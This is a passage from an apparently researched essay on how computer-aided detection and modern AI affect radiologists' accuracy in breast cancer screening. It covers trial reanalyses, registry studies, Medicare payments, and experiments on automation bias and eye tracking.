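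Those two numbers leave out how the 44 readers did on difficult cancers and how the six did on easier ones. In the trial's raw counts, which Alberdi and colleagues published in 2005, readers made 220 decisions about cancers that were right only with prompts and 202 that were right only without them, a net gain of 18. The 44 readers gained about 32 correct decisions on easier cancers and the six lost about 13 on difficult ones, a net gain of about 19. The two omitted results therefore add up to roughly zero, although one group may have gained what the other lost.

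Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the trial's null result to gains and losses that cancelled out. By this count, however, the six readers' loss offset less than half of the others' gain. Without that loss, sensitivity would have risen by about one percentage point instead of 0.6. The average change was near zero mainly because most readers gained so little.

### Thirteen decisions by six readers

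Povyakalo and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They drew the dividing lines after seeing which readers seemed to do worse with CAD, and the confidence intervals don't account for that choice. The loss also rests on very few decisions. Without CAD, the six readers recalled the woman in 36 of 89 decisions about difficult cancers, and a drop of 14.5 percentage points would reduce that to about 23. Because the same six people made these decisions about the same 15 cancers, they provide less information than 89 independent decisions would.

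The fitted curves are least reliable at the edges, where there are few readers. Only one of the 50 readers had an ability above 0.75, where the estimated loss is largest. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted separate models to interval cancers and to cancers found at screening, the largest loss and the largest gain in each model were both for the weakest reader in the trial. A flexible model can easily produce such swings from one person's decisions.

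Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. This conflicts with the reanalysis less than it seems to. If the six readers' results on easier cancers did not change, making 13 fewer correct decisions would lower their sensitivity over all 60 cancers by less than four percentage points, which is hard to detect in such a small group.

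### Could the six simply have been lucky?

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. A reader's score depends partly on luck, and the readers with the highest unaided scores are more likely than others to have had a lucky unaided session. Their luck would not carry over to the session with CAD, so they would probably score lower there even if the prompts had no effect.

Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), so picking readers by ability should not have favored those whose sensitivity happened to be high that day. This is only partly convincing, because sensitivity is one of the two components of the ability score, and a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that ability and sensitivity are unrelated.

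The table allows a rough worst-case estimate. Without CAD, the six readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 readers recalled 29%, a difference that Povyakalo and colleagues also describe as not significant. If that difference was pure luck, the six would normally have recalled about 26 of the 89 instead of 36. Their fall to 23 with CAD would then be a loss of three decisions, and luck would explain the other ten of the 13.

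The 2008 study of readers' drawings gives better evidence against luck. Alberdi and colleagues averaged each reader's ability over the sessions with and without CAD, so a lucky unaided session counted no more than a lucky session with prompts. They still found a significant negative effect for the top 10–20% of readers, on cancerous features that about half of all readers misjudged. This makes a real effect more likely, but it isn't a replication because the data came from the same trial, and they describe the results as preliminary.

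The 2008 result also makes the loss harder to explain, because it concerns features that the tool had marked correctly, so missing prompts can't have misled anyone about them. In the 2013 reanalysis, the effect on the six readers was not significant for either the cancers the tool had marked or those it had missed when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract the best readers. Alternatively, these readers may have seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a doubtful sign makes them less suspicious of it.

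Alberdi presented the study at a conference in Barcelona. According to a 2008 report by AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, the better readers were at telling cancers from non-cancers, the less likely they were to change their responses because of incorrect marks. That would fit a habit of discounting the computer's marks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best readers trust the computer too much.

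### Larger studies of skill and AI assistance

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) show how regression to the mean can mislead. They had 140 radiologists look for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities. When they measured each radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. Each extra point of unaided error, on a scale of 0 to 100, seemed to add roughly 0.36 points of benefit.

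They then measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, a method called split sampling. A chance mistake on one case could no longer both lower a radiologist's skill score and inflate the apparent benefit. The association shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Povyakalo and colleagues had used the same unaided readings for both measurements, so their result could be distorted in the same way.

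Less skilled radiologists may still benefit slightly more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists from the same chest X-ray dataset and also used separate cases to measure their skill and the effect of AI. AI raised accuracy by 0.52 percentage points on average. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 points less, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

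The difference grew to 0.69 points (p = 0.005) when Martin compared radiologists who were equally well calibrated, meaning that their average confidence differed from their accuracy by the same amount. At that size, a radiologist one standard deviation above average would be about as accurate with AI as without it. This supports the direction of the British finding but gives little reason to expect losses near 14.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because Martin measured accuracy over all cases, while the British loss concerned only difficult cancers.

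Discriminating ability also differs from experience. When mammogram readers using modern AI were compared by experience, the pattern was reversed, and the inexperienced readers were more easily misled, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

### If the best checkers lose most

Organisations that want people to catch a machine's errors will choose their best people. If the loss is real, it affects these same people, and it occurs in cases where the machine is little help. The CAD tool correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers.

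If the estimates are taken at face value, the six best readers recalled about 26% of the difficult cancers with CAD, slightly fewer than the 29% the other readers recalled without it. A screening service that sent its hardest films to its best readers with CAD would then do no better than one that sent them to ordinary readers without it. An audit of average sensitivity would not reveal this, because the average rose slightly in the trial. However, CAD doesn't always miss the cancers that people find difficult, so the 14.5-point loss is not a measured fall in the catch rate.

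One response would be to fit the tool to the reader. Alberdi and colleagues raise the possibility that CAD is inadvisable for some readers, and a member of the Barcelona audience suggested settings that adapt to skill. But a service would first have to identify those readers. Yu and colleagues found that none of years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or familiarity with AI tools predicted who benefited. They recommend testing each radiologist with the AI system, on cases like those in the clinic, before deciding whether to provide it. They also found that radiologists who did better without AI generally still did better with it, so choosing skilled overseers remains sensible even if some gain nothing from the aid.

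None of this shows that the six readers became less skilled, although people have come to read the finding that way. In *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017), Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini warn that deskilling can affect doctors' ability to form their own opinions, and give the British result as their first example. They describe it as a 14% decrease in sensitivity, but the decrease was 14.5 percentage points, equal to more than a third of the difficult cancers that the six had been finding.

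McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues object in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017) that the loss affected only six of 50 readers, that the software was old, and that the other 44 improved on easier cancers. McDonald worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, but these points are correct. The paper omits a more basic objection, that the trial never measured deskilling.

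As in the other British experiments, nobody retested the readers without prompts after months of using them, so the data can't show whether their skill declined. At most, the six readers did worse while the prompts were in front of them. If the prompts distracted them, even "automation bias" is the wrong term, because they were not following the prompts.

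## Computer-aided detection in routine screening, 1998 to 2015

Readers in the British experiments had little practice with CAD and knew they were in a study. In the United States, radiologists soon used the same kind of tool every day on ordinary patients, and registries recorded which patients turned out to have cancer. These records show what happened when CAD became routine, although they are harder to interpret than experimental results.

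### How CAD spread

CAD was approved in 1998 after promising results on test sets. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe the early studies supporting CAD as laboratory work that measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Such tests couldn't show how many more cancers radiologists would find with CAD, because a mark helps only if the radiologist had overlooked the cancer and then takes the mark seriously.

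In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress voted that year to make Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pay extra for it, and the higher payments began in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Medicare paid $16.50 per examination for computer-aided detection in 2008, according to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011). By 2015 the fee had fallen to about $7, but many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year.

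CAD had attractions besides money. Yee quotes Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, who pointed out that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment and that radiologists found the marks comforting. Berry added that the marks, or their absence, might be an effective defence in a malpractice suit. If so, radiologists had a reason to defer to a missing mark even when it gave them little information about the patient.

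### More recalls, but no more invasive cancers

In 2007 Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally supported network that links mammography records to cancer registries. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that an accompanying editorial called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening at the time.

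Seven of the 43 facilities began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and they performed about 20% more biopsies per mammogram. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD marks well. The benefit of finding more DCIS is doubtful, because some cases would become invasive but others would never harm the woman.

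The main harm in this study was false alarms. The American radiologists recalled more healthy women when they used CAD, whereas readers in the British experiments had if anything recalled fewer. Fenton's team found no sign that the increase faded as months passed.

MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) describes a larger study by Fenton and colleagues, which covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women between 1998 and 2006. Of its 90 facilities, 25 adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. CAD was again associated with lower specificity, though the difference was smaller, and sensitivity was about the same with and without it. The invasive cancers that radiologists found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it.

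The 2011 study also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In the raw figures, which Yee reports, detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 mammograms after facilities adopted CAD. But when Fenton's team compared CAD with no CAD across all the facilities, adjusting for the women's characteristics, the year and other factors, the odds of detecting a cancer were practically equal.

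### The largest study

Lehman and colleagues used the same consortium's records to study digital mammography, which had largely replaced film by the time they published. They analysed 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, used CAD for 495,818 of them. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3,159 women within a year of a screen and before the next one. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist had called that screen negative.

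CAD made little difference overall. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. They found more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations compared with 0.9. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the tool did not change the results, so inexperience with CAD doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

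However, these averages come from partly different groups of radiologists, since 82 of the 271 always used CAD and 82 never did. If the clinics that bought CAD employed weaker radiologists, CAD would look worse than it was.

### The 107 radiologists who read both ways

The other 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site, so the same people can be compared under both conditions. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it, which was not a significant difference.

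Lehman and colleagues express the difference in sensitivity as an odds ratio of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.97. The odds of detecting a cancer are the probability of detecting it divided by the probability of missing it. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that CAD made no difference. Starting from the sensitivity without CAD, the calculation goes like this:

odds without CAD = 0.896 / 0.104 ≈ 8.6

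odds with CAD = 8.6 × 0.53 ≈ 4.6

sensitivity with CAD = 4.6 / (1 + 4.6) ≈ 82%

Of 1,000 women with cancer, radiologists would miss 104 without CAD and, at an odds ratio of 0.53, about 180 with it. The ratio compares odds, so it does not mean that they found only 53% as many cancers. The 82% they would find with CAD differs slightly from the 83.3% above because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for the woman's age, her race or ethnicity, and the time since her last mammogram.

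The confidence interval is very wide. Radiologists with CAD could miss as many as about 286 of the 1,000 cancers or as few as about 107, which is only three more than without CAD.

The table sets this comparison beside the others. An odds ratio below 1 means that radiologists did worse with CAD.

| Study | Sensitivity, odds ratio | Specificity, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton 2007, film | 1.46 (0.81 to 2.63) | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) |
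| Fenton 2011, film | 1.06, not significant | 0.87, significant |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.97) | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the excess of false alarms disappears and sensitivity gets worse. Radiologists may have acted on too many marks at first, then learned to ignore the false ones but also started relying on the tool to find cancers. This is speculative, because the software, the type of image and the method of comparison also changed from study to study, and most of the sensitivity estimates are too imprecise to establish a trend.

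### Reliance, different clinics or chance

Lehman suggested that radiologists might be "overly dependent on the technology" and ignore suspicious areas it had not marked, according to Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). The laboratory evidence on unmarked cancers makes this plausible. But the study did not separate cancers the software had marked from those it had not, so it can't show how often radiologists caught the unmarked ones.

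The size of the drop is also hard to explain by missing marks alone. In Taplin's experiment, CAD lowered the catch rate for unmarked cancers by about seven percentage points. A fall of that size would lower overall sensitivity by only 0.7 points if the software left a tenth of cancers unmarked, and by less than two if it left a quarter unmarked. Overall sensitivity among the 107 radiologists fell by 6.3 points. If they caught marked cancers equally well with and without CAD, their catch rate for unmarked ones would have had to fall by 25 points with a quarter of cancers unmarked, or by 63 points with a tenth unmarked. Radiologists may well rely on the tool more in a busy clinic than in an experiment, but probably not enough to explain falls that large.

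Differences between clinics and patients could account for some of the gap. A radiologist may read for one clinic with CAD and another without, and the cancers at one may be easier to see than those at the other. In the full study, 73% of the examinations with CAD were of women whose last mammogram was about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those without CAD. A longer interval between mammograms gives a tumour more time to grow. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women whose last mammogram was 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those with an interval of 21 to 27 months.

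Lehman and colleagues adjusted for that gap, but their analysis of the 107 radiologists did not adjust for breast density, the clinic or the year. Density data were missing for 40% of examinations without CAD. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD on more difficult mammograms, which would lower sensitivity with CAD even if the tool did no harm.

Chance could also plausibly explain the finding, despite the size of the study. The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, the mammograms read without CAD would include roughly 225 cancers, or about two per radiologist. The radiologists missed 10.4% of these, or about 24. At the rate they missed cancers with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The finding therefore depends on a difference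 of around 14 cancers.

Lehman and colleagues say that this subgroup result "should be interpreted with caution". It still deserves some weight, because the comparison was one of their two main sensitivity analyses rather than a striking result picked from dozens of subgroups. A separate analysis of 135 radiologists, which considered sensitivity and specificity together, also found significantly lower accuracy with CAD, although it did not compare each radiologist only with themselves.

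The evidence that CAD had no benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. If CAD had substantially raised sensitivity in everyday use, studies this large should have shown some sign of it. CAD plausibly made radiologists miss more cancers than they did without it, but the true effect is probably smaller than an odds ratio of 0.53 implies.

### Why the comparison can't show deskilling

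The 107 radiologists did worse on the mammograms they read with CAD, but even if CAD caused the entire drop, that would not show deskilling. Deskilling would appear as a decline over the years in how well they read mammograms without CAD, which Lehman and colleagues did not track.

Deskilling could have made the gap look smaller, because if years of CAD had weakened these radiologists' unaided reading, their detection rate without CAD would have fallen towards their rate with it. There is no obvious sign of this. Half of the 107 used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, yet as a group they detected 89.6% of cancers without it, slightly more than the 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study. But the clinics and patients differed, and nobody knows how good these radiologists were before they started using CAD, so they may once have been better.

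### One reader with CAD against two readers

The strongest evidence in favour of CAD came from the CADET II trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported the trial, which tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. It enrolled 31,057 women at three English screening centres. Most had their mammograms read both by two readers without CAD and by a single reader with it, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison.

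Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers, or about 140 more recalls among the roughly 28,000 women compared.

The two methods found partly different cancers. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, report that both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. Two readers therefore found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that the two readers missed. These numbers add up to 227, so the total excludes any cancers that both methods missed, and the sensitivity of about 87% for each is an overestimate. The comparison is still fair, because including those cancers would lower both sensitivities by the same proportion.

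CADET II is hard to reconcile with the American studies. A second reader normally finds a useful number of extra cancers, so if one reader with CAD can match two, CAD presumably improves a single reader's performance. One likely reason for the different results is that every reader in CADET II had at least six years' experience, read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and worked under a trial protocol. Many American radiologists read far fewer mammograms. In Fenton's 2007 study, radiologists who reported reading more than 2,000 a year accounted for only about half of the mammograms read with CAD.

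Azavedo and colleagues screened 1,049 abstracts, found four studies that met their criteria, and judged only CADET II to be of more than low quality. They were not persuaded that the result would hold elsewhere, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD is as accurate as two.

The trial also does not settle the question of oversight, because it did not compare the same reader with and without CAD on cancers the software did not mark.

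### The dispute over the American studies

Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* describes several objections that supporters of CAD raised to Fenton's work. They pointed out that only seven facilities and 7% of the mammograms in the 2007 study involved CAD, and that different radiologists read with and without it. In 2011, Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, accepted that the new study reflected the technology of its time but said that CAD had improved enormously since then.

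They also had a competing study from 2008, in which Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 screening mammograms from his own practice. According to Azavedo and colleagues' review, one reader with CAD had a sensitivity of 90.4%, compared with 88.0% for double reading, and recalled fewer women. But the study was retrospective, and the two methods covered different mammograms. Double reading also found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women, though that difference was not significant.

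Lehman and colleagues answered some of the objections by using digital images, leaving out the first year of use and comparing the same radiologists with and without computer-aided detection. They couldn't fully answer the complaint about old software, because their data ended in 2009, six years before publication. Any study that waits for cancers to appear will describe software that has since been updated. That is a good reason not to apply these results to modern AI without fresh evidence, but it also means a manufacturer can always say the latest version is better.

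The other defence was that radiologists were using CAD badly. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some looked at the marks before the images, when they were meant to do the opposite. Fenton likewise thought that radiologists in daily practice might follow the routine less strictly than those in a study, which would explain why small studies had been more encouraging. If they are right, the software may have been better than its results suggest. This is still a concern for anyone relying on human oversight, because the intended routine protects the radiologist's independent judgement, and these clinics apparently had no reliable way to make busy people follow it.

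Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, read the 2011 study differently, as a warning that radiologists might be getting complacent as CAD improved and might no longer be pursuing subtle masses and asymmetries as they should. CAD was worse at marking these than calcium specks, so they were the findings that most required a careful human reader.

### What happened to the payments

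American clinics kept using CAD despite the studies. HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) describes how a team led by John Keen, a Chicago radiologist, surveyed a random sample of 400 certified mammography facilities. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of those with digital mammography used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Keen's team suggested that radiologists valued CAD's help with calcium specks, and either did not know about the consortium's studies or did not accept them.

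Fenton argued in a 2015 editorial that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). Medicare kept covering it but stopped paying for it separately on 1 January 2017, when the billing codes for CAD disappeared and new definitions of a mammogram included it, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). AAPC, an organisation for medical billing specialists, says the change was made because most facilities already used CAD. According to calculations in *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*, clinics received less for a screening mammogram than they had under the old mammogram and CAD fees combined. From then on, Medicare paid them the same amount whether or not the radiologist used CAD.

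## Mammogram readers given wrong advice by modern AI

Modern AI systems make fewer mistakes than CAD did, so they should mislead readers less often. But each mistake could do more harm, because a reader who has seen the software get many cases right has good reason to trust it when it is wrong. An experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026 suggests that readers still miss cancers when the software misses them.

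### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 sets of mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 sets with Lunit's AI software, which in this study marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100.

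The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught ten (71%) without AI but only five or six (39%) with it. In the 2004 British study, readers with CAD also caught 39% of the cancers the machine missed, but readers without it caught 57%, so the gap in the newer study is nearly twice as wide. The newer result is also more convincing because the same people read under both conditions.

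The AI's false alarms did not lead to more false recalls. The median reader correctly cleared three of those 14 healthy women without the AI and five or six with it, a rise in median specificity from 21% to 39%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) summarises an editorial in which the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser contrasts the readers' good judgement about false alarms with their automation bias on missed cancers.

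But readers may have been following the AI in both situations. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the false alarms, a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. This counts as a false alarm in the study because a score of 10% was enough for a mark, but a reader already worried about the area could easily find a score of 35% reassuring. If the other false alarms had similarly low scores, the improvement is weak evidence that readers can reject bad advice.

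### Misled, or just less willing to recall?

Readers who simply recalled fewer women in the second session would also miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. AI may well lead readers to recall fewer women. In a Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists also read without AI first and with it six weeks later. With AI, their sensitivity fell by a relative 7% and their specificity rose by a relative 28%. The average time for double-reading an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13.

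A related weakness of Taib and colleagues' design is that the AI session always came second, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the results.

An experiment in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, avoids both problems. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, once without AI and once with each of two ways of displaying its results. The order of the sessions was random. The AI system, Transpara, gave misleading results for 48 of the mammograms, with low scores for women with cancer or high scores for healthy women.

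Gommers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who guesses scores 0.5. The AUC depends only on how readers rank the women, so it does not change if readers become more or less willing to recall them.

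| AI result | AUC without AI | AUC with AI (two displays) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (102 women) | 0.90 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Misleading (48 women) | 0.38 | 0.23 and 0.21 |

All four differences from unaided reading are statistically significant, so neither stricter recall decisions nor the order of the sessions can explain them. The radiologists' judgement improved when the AI was right and got worse when it was wrong.

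Even without AI, the radiologists scored below 0.5 on the misleading cases, so they tended to find the healthy women more suspicious than the women with cancer. As with CAD, people also tended to misread the cases that the software got wrong.

The catch rate also fell, from 27% without AI (22 correct recalls out of 81) to 20% with one display (16 out of 81) and 12% with the other (10 out of 81). Each total of 81 comes from nine readers and apparently only nine missed cancers. Neither fall is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

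Gommers' experiment makes it likely that the AI did mislead Taib and colleagues' readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because ten readers and 14 cancers are too few for a precise estimate. According to Hall, Taib and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one company's product and that the readers had little experience with AI. With practice, readers might learn which cancers the software tends to miss, or they might come to trust it more. The readers did not work unaided again after the AI session, so the experiment also could not test for deskilling.

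The test set was also very different from the cases seen in a clinic, because nearly a quarter of it was cancers that the AI had missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of real screening examinations published between 2019 and 2022. At a threshold that produced false alarms in about 11% of examinations, the AI missed a cancer in about 0.12%, or roughly one in 800. Readers who see so few misses might trust the AI more than those in the experiment did, so the fall of 32 percentage points could be too low an estimate for routine work as well as too high.

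Clauser is particularly concerned about changes in the software or the mammography equipment. Radiologists who are used to an AI system that works well may not notice if an update makes it worse. The British readers in 2004 were in a similar position, and few of them noticed that the tool was missing more cancers.

### Wrong answers and experienced readers

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gave radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category for the whole examination. BI-RADS is a standard set of categories for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms and believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next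 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, but their accuracy differed widely when it was wrong. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would therefore have trouble telling from routine results which of its radiologists could catch the AI's errors.

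The table compares mammograms that came with correct suggestions to those that came with wrong ones, so the falls don't measure the effect of wrong suggestions compared with no suggestions. Choosing the exact category is also a finer judgement than deciding whether to recall a woman, so some of the wrong answers might have made no difference to her care.

More experienced readers were misled somewhat less often in other studies too. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, breast radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 decisions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%, a difference of about seven decisions in 60.

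A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper contrast between inexperienced and very experienced readers when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable with or without AI.

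Pathologists show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct initial judgement after the AI gave wrong advice. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Overseers' confidence in their AI-assisted decisions is therefore not a reliable sign that they are checking the AI's advice.

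These results don't necessarily contradict the reanalysis of the British CAD trial, in which CAD hurt the best readers most. Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by experience, while the British researchers ranked readers by how well they told cancers from normal mammograms in the trial. A reader with five years' experience may do better on that measure than one with 20.

The advice also differed, in that a suggested category gave an unsure beginner a complete answer to adopt, while a CAD prompt left the judgement to the reader. Knowing what cancer looks like should help someone reject a wrong answer, but it may not keep them from being distracted by many marks on a screen.

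Finally, Dratsch and colleagues looked specifically at wrong suggestions, whereas the British loss occurred on cancers that were difficult for people, whether or not the computer had marked them. That loss may also partly reflect luck in the unaided session. Experience could therefore protect readers against wrong advice even if CAD did make the best readers worse at difficult cancers.

Experience gives only limited protection against wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and half of the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had at least 14 years' experience.

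### When the AI is nearly always right

The most favourable evidence comes from an earlier Dutch experiment. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with the AI system Transpara. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Each reading took about half a minute with or without AI.

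In the Dutch study, too, the AI session came second, but the radiologists did better in it. This makes it less likely that Taib and colleagues' readers did worse merely because they were reading the films again. Some of the Dutch radiologists' improvement could still come from having seen the films before, although they had received no feedback on their first answers.

The radiologist with the lowest unaided AUC improved most with AI, from 0.90 to 0.97, while the one with the highest gained about 0.01. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, and the best reader had little room to improve. Still, none of the 12 radiologists had a lower AUC with AI, so there is no sign in this study that AI harmed strong readers overall.

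The AI was very good, and the cases suited it. Alone, it achieved an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help. It put no cancers in its low-risk category and no healthy women in its very-high-risk category. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the advice is good, but it could hardly test whether radiologists would catch a serious mistake.

But there were some milder mistakes. The full results in Gommers' thesis show how the radiologists did on women in each of the AI's risk categories.

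| AI's risk category | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No cancers | No cancers | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| Intermediate | 46% | 40% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Medium-high | 54.9% | 61.8% | 46% | 40% |
| Very high | 89.5% | 95.6% | No healthy women | No healthy women |

The radiologists improved on cancers with high scores and on healthy women with low ones. They did slightly worse on the four cancers the AI rated only intermediate risk and on the four healthy women it rated medium-high. Each drop was only three decisions out of 48, so neither means much alone, but both are in the direction one would expect if the radiologists were following the AI.

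Two of these women illustrate the pattern. One was a 50-year-old with a poorly defined mass in her left breast, which turned out to be cancer. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, but only four did with the AI, which put her in the intermediate category. The other was a healthy 59-year-old whom the AI put in the medium-high category. Six radiologists recalled her without AI, and ten did with it.

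With AI, the radiologists also spent less time on women in the low-risk category (an average of 20 seconds each instead of 25) and more on those in the medium-high category (47 seconds instead of 37). In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move more quickly through clearly normal cases. This is efficient if the low scores are right, but a woman whose cancer the AI missed would also be in the low-risk group and get the same quick look.

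### Where the readers looked

Eye tracking records fixations, the brief pauses of the gaze during which people take in detail. In the 2025 Dutch experiment, the radiologists' fixations covered 11.1% of the breast area without AI and 9.5% with it. With AI, they spent longer looking at regions that contained cancer, an average of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but they did not reach those regions any sooner.

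The radiologists saw the AI's overall risk category as soon as they opened an examination, but had to click a button to see its marks. They covered 7.5% of the breast area before clicking and 4.7% afterwards. They seem to have done much of their usual search first and then concentrated on the marks.

Gommers and colleagues interpret the narrower coverage as a more efficient search, since experienced radiologists also look at less of the image and make better decisions. They acknowledge that a narrower search could make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer outside the marked areas. Computer marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, readers who saw the marks took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

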